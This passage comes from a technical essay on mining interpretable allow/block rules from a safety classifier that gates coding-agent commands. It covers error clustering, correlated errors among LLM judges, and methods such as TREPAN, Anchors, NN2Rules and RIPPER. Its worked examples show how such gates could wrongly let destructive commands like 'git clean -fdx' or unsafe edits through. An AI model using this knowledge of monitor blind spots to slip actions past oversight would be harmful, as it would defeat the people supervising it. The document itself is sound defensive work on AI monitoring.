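The harm from the 80 errors depends on where they fall. Suppose first that they are scattered. Three of the wrong blocks might be runs of `npm test`, a command that the classifier allowed 497 other times. A rule allowing `npm test` would have a purity of 99.4% against the classifier's labels, and it would correct the three mistakes. Scattered wrong allows are harder to correct. If the classifier allowed 1,500 edits to source files and six of them added a password, a rule allowing such edits would let the same six through. But the rule would be no worse than the classifier on those edits, and it would have been extracted even without the six errors.

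Now suppose that all 80 errors are runs of `git clean -fdx`, which deletes every file that git does not track, including new source files and local settings. The classifier allowed every run as routine tidying, with a confidence of about 0.97, but the reviewers would have blocked them all. The error rate over the 8,000 labels is still 1%, but extraction now finds the rule "if the command is `git clean -fdx`, allow". This rule has a support of 80 and a purity of 100% against the classifier's labels, but 0% against the reviewers' labels. A stricter purity threshold would not remove it, because its measured purity is already 100%. The rule would also keep allowing the command after a better classifier was installed, because the new classifier would never receive the command.

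Errors in learned classifiers often cluster like this because the models rely on surface cues. Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard flagged 23% of harmless prompts that contained alarming phrases, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. When they revealed prompts to guard models a piece at a time, several models' estimates of harm jumped from low to nearly certain at a single telling phrase. Shell notation caused a similar cluster of false blocks in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests. At least some of a team's confident errors will therefore probably share a pattern that a rule can detect.

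### When a rule matches actions the classifier was unsure about

Selecting by confidence also introduces a bias. An extracted rule decides on an action without running the classifier, so it has no confidence score to check. It matches every action that satisfies its predicates, including the kinds of actions that the threshold removed from the log.

The entry `make clean && make` had a confidence of 0.81, so the company dropped it. Suppose the log contains 250 `make` commands, and the classifier allowed 190 of them with a confidence of at least 0.95, all correctly. A rule allowing `make` looks perfect on the kept actions. But it also matches the other 60, and reviewers would reject 15 of those. The rule's real error rate combines the two groups:

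error = s × (error where sure) + (1 − s) × (error where unsure)

Here, s is the share of the rule's matches that cleared the threshold. The result is 0.76 × 0% + 0.24 × 25%, or 6%, three times the company's limit for allow verdicts. The company applied that limit only to the verdicts it kept, so a rule that also matches other decisions can exceed it.

The team can fix this by running every candidate rule over all 10,000 actions before accepting it. If many of a rule's matches fall below the confidence threshold, the team can add a predicate that excludes them or have people review a sample. The classifier's labels are weak evidence for these matches, since 42 of the 160 allow verdicts below 0.95 in the reviewed sample were wrong.

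A similar bias can make one classifier look better than another. *UniGuard* (2026) points out that a poorly calibrated guardrail can seem accurate because it accepts only a small set of easy cases. Comparing classifiers when each keeps the same share of its decisions avoids this.

### Checking the confident labels

The easiest check is to run the classifier again on the actions it was sure about and drop any whose verdict changes. This removes unstable labels but not mistakes the classifier repeats. For example, the classifier would probably allow `git clean -fdx` every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples from the model all match it.

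Reasoning may make these errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on four-option science questions, for example, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. A classifier that can only allow or block has just one possible wrong verdict for each action, so differences among its wrong verdicts can't reveal an error.

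Meta tests its data classifier in a related way, by removing one piece of context at a time and classifying the item again. If removing a single weak signal changes the answer, the item goes to review. This can reveal answers that depend on an accidental clue, such as a folder name. It would not help if the classifier misunderstood the command itself.

A second model is a more independent check only if the two models make unrelated mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

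The effect on the log is easy to estimate. If two models each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong on the same action is:

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With e = 1% and independent errors, both models would be wrong on about one of the 8,000 actions. With ρ = 0.56, they would both be wrong on about 45, so the check would miss more than half of the 80 errors. This correlation comes from comparisons of chat responses and could be higher or lower for confident verdicts on commands.

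It is not clear how to choose a second model that makes different errors from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. Among frontier models, however, Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation across providers as between three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a smaller open-weight one cut the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time, so requiring their agreement would discard many correct labels. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided roughly as much information as two or three independent ones on a language-inference task.

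Using several prompts with one model is probably weaker still. Meta runs three judges with different prompts on one model, deliberately not the classifier's, and treats their agreement as a sign of stability. That reading is sensible, because Hossain and colleagues found that correlation between prompt styles was at least as high as correlation within them on their main benchmark. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a gate for agent actions covered later, sets a confidence threshold for each judge and stores a verdict as a precedent only when two judges agree.

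Human audits are the best way to find errors that models share, but a small random audit can miss a whole family of commands. A random sample of 100 from the 8,000 kept actions has a 37% chance of containing no `git clean -fdx` command. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to 5%, but would still miss a family of only 20 commands 47% of the time. Reviewers should also read the errors as well as count them, because if all eight wrong allows in the company's sample had been the same command, that would have mattered far more than the 1% error rate. Meta widens its audits when its agreement statistics suggest that the labels are noisy.

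Sampling from each candidate rule is more efficient. A reviewer who checked five actions from the `git clean -fdx` rule would find all five wrong and reject the rule. Five actions are too few to reliably catch a rule that is wrong 10% of the time, because all five would look fine in 59% of audits. Proving that every rule is safe would take far more labels. Priye and colleagues calculate that showing an error rate below 10% for each of fifty groups takes 450 reviewed examples per group if the true rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. A team with limited reviewing time could check a handful of actions for every rule and use larger samples only for rules that allow deletions, pushes or outgoing data.

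## Extracting rules by querying the classifier or reading its weights

The company now has 8,000 confident verdicts, each with its row of predicates. The next section describes how to search those rows for patterns, but two older approaches extract rules from the classifier itself. Querying methods treat the classifier as a black box, giving it new inputs and generalising from its outputs. Weight-reading methods derive rules from the network's parameters, so they need access to its internals but no examples. Research papers usually call querying methods "pedagogical" and weight-reading methods "decompositional".

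Querying is most useful for actions that rarely appear in the log. If the log contains only four deletions outside the project, a rule about them would rest on four verdicts. A querying method can generate a hundred more such deletions and run the classifier on each one. This is safe because nobody executes the commands.

### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which copies a network's decisions into a decision tree. Each internal node of the tree tests the input, each leaf gives a verdict, and the path from the top to a leaf is a rule. TREPAN works as follows:

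1. The network labels all the training examples. TREPAN uses these labels and not the original ones, because the aim is to copy the network.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity the most.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, TREPAN generates more. It draws a random value for each feature, based on how common the values are in the training data, and keeps to the conditions on the path to the leaf. The network labels these too.
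4. TREPAN splits the leaf with the test that best separates the network's verdicts. The test can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. A leaf is final once TREPAN is 95% sure that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same verdict. Growth also stops when the tree has 15 tests.

For step 2, TREPAN gives each leaf n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. Suppose 60% of the company's actions reach a leaf where the tree matches the classifier 99% of the time, and 5% reach one where it matches 70% of the time. The scores are 0.006 and 0.015, so TREPAN works on the smaller leaf first.

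Ordinary tree learning has less data for choosing each split as the tree gets deeper, and the extra queries in step 3 solve this problem. On four datasets, Craven and Shavlik's trees matched the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases and were more accurate than trees grown directly from the training data. For heart disease, TREPAN's tree was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary tree and 84.5% for the network. But these were small networks on simple problems, and even the best tree changed about 4% of the verdicts, which would be 400 actions in the company's log.

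A later method, TREPAC, calculates how much data the tree needs for a statistical guarantee on its error. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies it to classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. Such a guarantee covers inputs like the ones used as queries, so it may not hold for real traffic if the made-up actions do not resemble real ones.

TREPAN copies every verdict, including the doubtful ones. To restrict it to confident decisions, a team could add a third label, "unsure", for any query where the classifier's confidence is below the threshold. Leaves where this label is the most common would abstain. Discarding the unsure queries instead would bring back the earlier problem with `make`, because the tree would learn only from the 190 confident commands and allow all 250. With the third label, only 76% of the `make` commands count as "allow",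 so the leaf fails the 95% test and TREPAN looks for another condition.

### Anchors: growing a rule from one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, start from a single decision and look for conditions that are enough to produce it. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the original input, that keeps the verdict nearly constant when everything else changes. With f for the classifier, x for the original input, A for the conditions and z for an altered copy drawn from a distribution D, the two measures are:

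- precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z)
- coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

The method searches for the anchor with the widest coverage among those with at least 95% precision. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires 95% certainty that the anchor's precision meets that threshold.

The search starts with an empty rule, which matches everything, and adds one condition at a time. To test a candidate rule on tabular data, it holds the rule's conditions fixed, fills in the rest of the row from another real example, and runs the classifier on the result. It uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and keeps the ten best for the next round.

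Take the deletion of the build folder, which the classifier allowed. With invented figures, the search might compare these candidates:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The command deletes files | 62% | 6% |
| … and every target is inside the project | 88% | 5% |
| … and git tracks nothing in the targets | 96% | 3% |
| … and the agent created the targets | 99% | 2% |

The search would choose the third row, because it passes 95% precision and covers more than the fourth. But only the fourth condition protects uncommitted source files. Such files are rare among the altered copies, so leaving them unprotected lowers precision by only a few points. A team using this method for a gate would need a higher minimum precision for deletions, or a list of conditions that every rule allowing a deletion must include.

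On three tabular datasets with three classifiers each, the anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but a single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases on average, so a rule set needs many anchors. On data about released prisoners, one anchor for a boosted-tree classifier covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen for their joint coverage covered about half. Two anchors with different verdicts can match the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest alerting the user if it happens, but a gate could abstain instead.

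One of their examples also supports leaving out doubtful decisions. A model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race and occupation, so it matches almost nobody else. Starting only from confident decisions avoids many such rules, but an anchor built from a confident decision can still cover doubtful ones. The remedy is to count an altered copy towards precision only if it keeps the verdict and its confidence also clears the threshold. If the classifier allowed all 250 `make` commands but only 190 cleared the threshold, precision would be 100% under the original definition and 76% under the stricter one.

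### A security classifier with yes-or-no inputs

The published case closest to a gate is probably a detector for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. Mereani and Howe (2021), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Other Classifiers Applied to XSS Detection*, trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 34 yes-or-no features, such as whether the text contains "alert" or a particular symbol. Such a network is equivalent to a table with one verdict for each combination of features, but 34 features give about 17 billion rows, too many to fill in.

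They therefore built a smaller table from the most informative features. For each row, they took 1,024 scripts from the training data, overwrote those features with the row's values, and recorded the network's most common verdict. They used real scripts because random values for the remaining features had given poor results in earlier work. A program then merged rows into shorter rules for harmless scripts, and any script that matched none of these rules counted as malicious.

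| Features in the table | Rules after merging | Attacks missed, of 10,000 | Harmless scripts flagged, of 14,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 246 | 7 |
| 8 | 29 | 438 | 12 |
| 10 | 62 | 200 | 3 |
| 12 | 229 | 38 | 3 |
| 16 | 2,488 | 6 | 18 |

The network missed two attacks and flagged 25 harmless scripts. Three rules came surprisingly close to matching it, but catching nearly all the attacks took 2,488 rules, which is too many for anyone to read carefully. The 16-feature table also took more than five days to compute.

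To save time, Mereani and Howe later started with 32 scripts per row and accepted the majority verdict if at least 25 agreed. Otherwise they doubled the sample, up to 128. The 16-feature rules were almost as accurate, missing 14 attacks and flagging 17 harmless scripts. A gate could use the same vote to decide when to abstain. If the verdicts for a row remain split, the features in the table don't determine the verdict, and no rule should cover that row.

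### NN2Rules: reading a small network's weights

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules by reading the network's weights rather than querying it. The method needs categorical inputs, such as yes-or-no predicates, and works with the common ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Within any region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off, the whole network computes a single weighted sum, so it is easy to work out when its output is positive.

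A toy network for deletions shows the idea. Let d be 1 if the command deletes files, o be 1 if a target is outside the project, and t be 1 if git tracks a file in the target. Each is otherwise 0. The network has two hidden neurons and blocks when its score is positive:

- h₁ = max(0, d + o − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, d + t − 1)
- score = 8h₁ + 5h₂ − 4

If d is 0, both neurons output zero and the score is −4. If d is 1, the neurons simply output o and t, and the score is 8o + 5t − 4. That gives the complete rule list, with confidence computed from the score by the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score) for a block:

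| Conditions | Score | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | −4 | allow | 0.98 |
| Deletes, outside the project | 4 or 9 | block | at least 0.98 |
| Deletes, inside, tracked | 1 | block | 0.73 |
| Deletes, inside, untracked | −4 | allow | 0.98 |

Every possible input matches exactly one rule, and each rule comes from the network's arithmetic. The full list therefore computes the same function as the network, so its fidelity is 100%.

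Weight reading is the easiest of these methods to restrict to confident decisions. The original method finds the conditions that put the score above zero. With the company's thresholds of 0.95 for allow and 0.93 for block, it would instead find those that put the score below −2.94 (allow) or above 2.59 (block). In the toy network, this removes the third rule and leaves the others unchanged. The restriction is exact, so the confident rules cannot cover a doubtful decision, although the scores may still be badly calibrated.

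The difficulty is the length of the list. Lal and Mithal used networks with only nine hidden neurons, in layers of six and three, and still got up to 12,802 rules for one of the two verdicts. Part of the reason is that their rules always test features in the same order, which splits what could be one broad rule into several narrow ones. They then kept only the rules that matched at least one training example:

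| Dataset | All rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For adult income, dropping 96% of the rules hardly changed the verdicts. The losses in fidelity were concentrated in unusual inputs, where the network also made more mistakes. The last two figures in the final column are rough because they correspond to only 32 errors for Nursery and 13 for Cars. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the shorter list was right whenever it disagreed with a wrong verdict from the network, so some of the lost fidelity improved accuracy. Overall, though, the shorter list was less accurate than the network on both datasets.

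For a gate, the discarded rules are the ones about actions nobody has logged yet, which may well include a new kind of attack. The shorter list in the experiment gave the other verdict by default to inputs that matched no rule, but a gate should send those inputs to the fallback.

### Do different runs produce the same rules?

Most recent work on these methods concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error how to act. The trained network, called a policy, chooses an action for each situation, much as a gate's classifier chooses a verdict for each action. The usual method is still close to TREPAN's. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits a tree to a large set of situations and choices generated by the policy, then prunes the tree. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that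 a tree of limited depth kept its policy's 100% success rate.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) improves the choice of queries. It runs the policy, groups the situations the policy meets into clusters, and queries the policy on slightly altered versions of the cluster centres, which avoids both impossible situations and thousands of near-copies of the same one. Each split in the resulting tree can combine several measurements, and the method merges neighbouring leaves where one formula fits both. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the original policy.

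ORCAID's next step would also be useful for gates. The extracted rules control the task for a while, the original policy labels the situations that arise, and the method retrains on those where the two clearly differ. A gate also affects which actions it later has to judge, since an agent whose command is blocked will usually try another one. Running draft rules in a test environment and having the classifier label the resulting actions would show which of them the rules get wrong.

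On nine control tasks, ORCAID generally matched the trained policies more closely than the alternatives did, and with smaller models. Each result averages nine runs, three extractions from each of three trained policies. This average can be good even if every run produces different rules. This matters for an audit because approval of one rule set doesn't cover the rules that the next training run produces.

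In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) compared the rules extracted from different training runs. Liu trained eight policies from different random starting points on each of two tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm). Liu divided each measurement into four ranges, so that all policies shared the same conditions, and logged each policy's actions during training. A condition became a rule if the policy had taken the same action there at least eight times and at least 70% of the time. The average overlap between two rule sets, calculated as the number of rules in both divided by the number in either, was 0.557 on CartPole and 0.096 on Acrobot.

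Even a fairly high overlap was poor evidence of similar behaviour. Two of the CartPole policies had an overlap of 0.58, and their rules agreed on all 77 conditions they shared. Yet on 10,000 new situations the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with two actions. In situations that the second policy tended to reach, the first policy chose one action in 4,994 of 5,000 cases, while the second chose each action about half the time. Liu also suspects that the ranges were so coarse that two policies could share a rule for a range and still differ on most situations within it.

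Another problem was that the rules were collected during training, when the policies picked actions partly at random, but in the tests the policies always took their top choice. Collecting the Acrobot rules from top choices instead raised the score of a combined rule set from −443 to −142, where −500 is the worst possible. A team should likewise query a language-model judge with the same settings it uses in the gate.

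Gate classifiers will probably agree with one another more than these policies did, because most agent actions have one right verdict and training pushes every run towards it, whereas there are many ways to balance a pole. A team that retrains its classifier should still compare the old and new rules by their verdicts on the same fresh actions, not by how many rules look alike.

Extracted rules can also vary when the classifier stays the same. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted known decision rules in models and had a language model work them out from ten labelled queries. All five runs recovered a simple rule, "year up to 2010", but none recovered a tree over fuel economy, interior and horsepower. For the tree, three runs produced rules that used interior and price, one used interior and two wrong fields, and one used fuel economy alone, with accuracies from 0.47 to 0.87.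 More queries would probably help, but a team that uses a language model to write rules should run it several times before trusting any one answer.

### Why language-model judges are harder

TREPAN and Anchors only need to query a classifier, so in principle they work on a language model that judges actions. The first difficulty is that the model reads text, so a query such as "deletes files: yes, inside the project: no, user asked: yes" has to be turned into a real command in a conversation, and different wordings of the same query may get different verdicts. Ribeiro and colleagues handle text by replacing words with similar ones. That works for film reviews, but changing one word in a shell command can produce a different operation or an error.

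Searching for rules directly also becomes prohibitively slow on long series of measurements, as Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) note in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*. Their method first scores how much each part of the input matters and then builds rules from the important parts. A coding agent's transcript can run to many thousands of words, so searching over predicates makes much more sense than searching over the text.

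Query time depends on the method. Wu and colleagues measured 3.3 seconds per command for their judge. At that rate, the 15,000 verdicts for a full TREPAN tree would take about 14 hours one at a time, plus time for the stopping tests. That is practical, especially in parallel. Mereani and Howe's 16-feature table needed 67 million verdicts, which would take seven years, or 80 days with 32 samples per row. If each anchor took 1,000 queries, anchors for all 8,000 kept decisions would take about ten months, so a team would do better to compute them only for actions that no earlier rule matches.

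Unrealistic queries are a more serious problem because they can distort the rules without anyone noticing. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it could generate a web request that deletes a git-tracked file. The judge would still return a verdict, and TREPAN would try to fit its tree to it. Mereani and Howe's approach of changing a few features of real examples carries over fairly well. For example, a program could replace the folder in a logged deletion with another folder from the log, then rerun the parser to compute the predicates. It would also have to change the conversation to match, or the user would appear to have asked for something else.

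Reading rules from weights does not work for modern language models. NN2Rules produced thousands of rules from nine hidden neurons, and these models have billions of weights. Their attention layers multiply signals together, so the models do not divide into regions where the output is a simple weighted sum. The weights of most commercial judges are also secret.

Language models can help with the text problem by supplying the conditions. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does this for a judge that detects harmful content, using models to propose and label concepts and a further step to verify them. The resulting rule sets were short and faithful to the judge, but participants in a user study struggled to understand them. Like the model-answered predicates described earlier, these conditions are slower and less repeatable than code.

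Another way is to train a small network to predict the judge's confident verdicts from the predicates, and then extract rules from the small network. With twelve predicates, a program can run the small network on all 4,096 possible rows in seconds, so there is no need to read its weights. The rules will match the small network exactly, so if it agrees with the judge on 96% of actions, they will too. The small network's verdicts on rows that never occur in the log are extrapolations, with no verdicts from the judge to check them against, so the company should keep only the rules that logged actions support.

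## Mining rules from a log of classified actions

A mining program can also extract rules from the company's log without querying the classifier again. It searches the 8,000 confident verdicts and their predicates for combinations of predicates that nearly always come with the same verdict. It evaluates each combination by its *support*, the number of logged actions it matches, and its *purity*, the share of those actions whose label agrees with the rule's verdict. The labels in this log come from the classifier, so high purity means only that a rule closely matches the classifier's verdicts.

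### The covering algorithm

Most rule miners find one rule, remove the actions it matches, and search what is left. Researchers call this covering, or separate-and-conquer. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) notes that many of the best current programs still work this way. In pseudocode:

```
rules = empty list
remaining = the 8,000 kept actions

repeat:
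    candidates = every combination of one to three predicates,
                 paired with a verdict (allow or block),
                 that reaches the minimum support and the
                 minimum purity within remaining
    if there are no candidates, stop
    best = the candidate with the highest purity
           (in a tie, the one with more support)
    add best to rules
    remove from remaining every action that best matches
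```

Removing the matched actions stops the next pass from finding slight variants of the same rule. *SCARI* (2021) similarly counts only examples that no earlier rule covers toward its minimum support, so each new rule has to cover new examples.

A combination, or conjunction, matches an action only if all its conditions hold. Each condition requires one predicate to be true or false, so twelve predicates give 2,048 combinations of up to three conditions, and a program can try them all. With 100 predicates there are about 1.3 million. Many programs therefore build each rule greedily, starting with no conditions and adding the most useful one at each step. A greedy search can miss two conditions that help only when used together. CN2, an older program, reduces this risk by keeping several partial rules at each step.

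The thresholds need to differ between verdicts. The classifier allowed 7,560 of the 8,000 kept actions, so a rule with no conditions at all, which allows everything, already has a purity of 94.5%. Small groups of actions also look perfect by luck. If a predicate has nothing to do with risk, the chance that the classifier allowed all n actions it matches is 0.945ⁿ. That is 57% for ten actions and falls below 5% only at 53. For blocks, the same chance is 0.3% with just two actions. The company therefore requires a support of 60 and a purity of 99% for allow rules, but only 20 and 95% for block rules. (Even so, common allows can crowd out rare blocks, as the section on fallbacks explains.)

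### One block rule and one allow rule

The effect of a second condition is easiest to see in counts. These are for the 8,000 kept actions:

| Rule | Actions matched | Classifier agreed | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block force-pushes | 90 | 66 | 73.3% |
| Block force-pushes to the main branch | 60 | 58 | 96.7% |
| Allow edits inside the project | 1,700 | 1,650 | 97.1% |
| Allow edits inside the project to files that git tracks | 1,500 | 1,498 | 99.9% |

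A rule that blocks every force-push fails the 95% threshold because developers often overwrite their own working branches, and the classifier usually allows it. Requiring that the push also target the main branch excludes 22 of the 24 allowed pushes, but also eight blocked ones. Those eight stay in the data, where another rule may cover them. The user had explicitly asked for each of the two remaining allowed pushes. The rule would block both, because neither of its conditions checks what the user said.

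With only its first condition, the allow rule has a purity of 97.1%, which is barely better than allowing everything. It would allow 50 edits that the classifier blocked. Of these, 48 changed files that git does not track, such as a settings file containing passwords or a script in `.git/hooks`, which git runs automatically. The second condition excludes all 48. It also excludes 152 edits that the classifier allowed, mostly to files the agent had just created.

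### Why the purest rule is often a poor choice

The pseudocode picks the candidate with the highest purity, which favours rules that match very few actions. A rule with enough conditions matches a single action and scores 100%. *Rule Induction with CN2* (Clark and Boswell) compares three rules in a problem with two equally common classes. The first covers 1,000 examples of its class and one counterexample, the second covers five examples and no counterexamples, and the third covers a single example. Ranking by purity puts the first rule last, though it is clearly the most trustworthy.

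They replaced purity with the Laplace estimate:

(matches that agree + 1) / (all matches + number of classes)

The three rules now score 99.8%, 85.7% and 66.7%. The change raised CN2's average accuracy on twelve datasets, mostly medical, by 6.4 percentage points compared with its original measure, which behaves much like purity. The company's force-push rule scores 59/62, or 95.2%, so it still passes, but a rule based on five actions, all blocked, would not.

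The estimate adds one imaginary example of each class. Clark and Boswell mention a more general version that adds examples in proportion to how common each class is, but it would be a bad choice for a gate because allow rules with little evidence would score nearly as high as well-supported ones. With two imaginary actions split 94.5% allow and 5.5% block, a rule covering five actions that were all allowed would score 98%, while a rule covering five that were all blocked would score only 73%. Neither estimate bounds a rule's error, which requires reviewed labels and a confidence interval.

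### Ordered lists and unordered sets

The basic algorithm produces an ordered list, because it evaluates each rule only on actions that no earlier rule matched. The gate therefore has to try the rules in the same order and stop at the first match. This prevents conflicts between rules, but each rule has to be read together with the ones before it. Clark and Boswell give the example of a list that begins "if it has feathers, it is a bird" and continues "otherwise, if it has two legs, it is a human". The second rule is false by itself, because birds also have two legs.

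The equivalent for a gate would be "if the action is a force-push to main, block" followed by "otherwise, if the action is a push, allow". If the team later removes the block rule, the allow rule will permit force-pushes to main, even though its text hasn't changed.

To mine an unordered set, CN2 works on one verdict at a time. After finding a rule, it removes only the matched actions that have that verdict. All actions with other verdicts stay in the data, so each rule is evaluated against every one of them. On the twelve datasets, Clark and Boswell found unordered sets two percentage points more accurate on average than ordered lists, but about twice as long.

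When rules in an unordered set conflict, CN2 adds up the training examples behind each matching rule and chooses the class with the larger total. In a gate, an allow rule for pushes based on 600 actions would then override a block rule for force-pushes to main based on 60. Blocking the action or abstaining is safer. For a security team, the unordered set is probably worth the extra length, because a reviewer can approve, change or delete one rule without rereading the rest.

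### How RIPPER differs

The best-known covering program is RIPPER, which Cohen built by improving an earlier program called IREP (*Fast Effective Rule Induction*, 1995). *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* describes RIPPER as still state of the art and hard to beat on both accuracy and simplicity.

RIPPER randomly puts two thirds of the remaining examples in a growing set and the rest in a pruning set. It grows a rule on the growing set by repeatedly adding the condition with the highest information gain:

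gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p is the number of matched actions with the rule's verdict, and n is the number of other matched actions. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after adding the condition. The gain increases with both the rise in purity and the number of correct matches. Over all the kept actions, "is a force-push" has a gain of 247 for a block rule. A condition that matched only five actions, all blocked, would have a gain of 21.

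Growth continues until the rule matches no counterexamples in the growing set, which usually takes it too far. RIPPER then prunes it by deleting conditions from the end whenever that raises

(p − n) / (p + n)

on the pruning set. Suppose the growing set contains 40 of the 60 force-pushes to main, including one that the classifier allowed. To exclude that one push, RIPPER might add a meaningless condition such as "the session is less than an hour old". On the pruning set, the longer rule matches nine blocked pushes and one allowed push and scores 0.80. Without the session condition, it matches 19 and one and scores 0.90, so RIPPER deletes the condition.

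IREP used a different pruning score, which in effect ranked rules by p − n. Cohen points out that this ranked a rule with 2,000 correct matches and 1,000 errors above one with 1,000 correct matches and a single error. RIPPER's scores for these rules are 0.33 and 0.998, respectively. This is a large improvement for a gate, because the old score would favor the rule that covers more actions even if it wrongly permitted a thousand of them.

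IREP also stopped as soon as a new rule was wrong more than half the time on the pruning set, which often happened by chance with rules that covered few examples. RIPPER instead counts the bits needed to write down the rules and their exceptions. It stops adding rules when this total is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far, then deletes rules whose removal lowers the total. Finally, it builds two alternatives to each rule, one from scratch and one by extending the existing rule, and keeps whichever of the three versions gives the lowest total.

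RIPPER with two rounds of this optimisation matched or beat C4.5rules, the leading rule learner of the time, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. It was also much faster. On an artificial problem with 500,000 noisy examples, RIPPER took 61 minutes of computing time, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would need 79 years. Speed hardly matters for the company's 8,000 actions, but it could matter for a large firm, whose agents could log that many in minutes.

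RIPPER learns rules for the rarest class first and none for the most common class, which becomes the default. On the company's log, it would produce only block rules, so a gate using them would allow everything else, including any dangerous command that has never appeared before. This needs to change before anyone uses RIPPER for a gate, and a team can do that by running it twice, once for each verdict, and abstaining when no rule matches.

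An old security experiment suggests how much it matters which class the rules describe. In *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection*, Lee and Stolfo (1998) ran RIPPER on logged system calls from the mail program sendmail, taken from both normal runs and attacks. By changing which class was slightly rarer in the training data, they got either rules for normal behaviour that treated everything else as suspicious, or rules for abnormal behaviour that treated everything else as fine. They then scored each run by the share of its trace that looked abnormal.

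Both kinds of rules recognised the types of attack in the training data. For one type missing from that data, the rules for normal behaviour marked 11.7% of the trace as abnormal, and the rules for abnormal behaviour marked 1.1%. The figures for a normal run were 1.0% and 0.2%, so the rules for abnormal behaviour separated the two by only 0.9 percentage points. The test used only 11 attack traces against one program, but it supports writing explicit rules for what is safe and leaving unfamiliar actions to a fallback. The rule sets were manageable, with 200 to 280 rules of two or three conditions each.

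RIPPER also leaves more cases to its default class than its accuracy figures indicate. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) found that RIPPER's rules covered an average of only 31% of test cases on twelve datasets, none about agents. The low coverage is partly by design, since RIPPER writes no rules for the default class. IDS, a newer method, covered 35%.

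Their alternative reverses the pseudocode's priorities. It discards every candidate rule below a minimum accuracy or above a maximum length, then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most examples, dropping candidates that overlap it too much. Antony and colleagues report more than 2.5 times the average coverage of IDS. Once a rule is pure enough, broader coverage helps a gate by saving more calls to the classifier. But the broadest allow rules are also the most likely to include actions that should not be allowed.

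### Allow rules that are too broad

Researchers in access control have studied this problem for years, because companies mine their access logs for rules about which employees may use which systems. In an example from Cotrini's thesis, 12 of an organisation's 16 French employees have access to a resource, so the rule "allow French employees" has a purity of 75%, compared with 67% for "allow engineers". But the four French employees without access are the organisation's only French technicians, and none of them has ever requested it. Allowing all French employees would therefore give access to a whole group for which the log contains no evidence.

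Cotrini's remedy is a measure called reliability. It is the lowest purity found in any sufficiently large subgroup of a rule's matches:

reliability(r) = the minimum purity of "r and c", over all extra conditions c that leave at least T matches

This includes the rule itself, with no extra condition. With T = 4, "allow French employees" has a reliability of 0, the figure for French technicians, and "allow engineers" has a reliability of 50%, the figure for American engineers. Reliability therefore reverses the ranking of the two rules.

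The company can apply the same test to its rule for edits to tracked files. The classifier allowed 1,498 of the 1,500 edits that matched the rule, a purity of about 99.9%. Suppose only eight of those edits were in the folder that holds the project's deployment scripts, and both blocked edits were among them. The purity within that folder is 75%. If the company excludes the folder, the rule loses eight matches and still covers 1,492 edits, all of which the classifier allowed.

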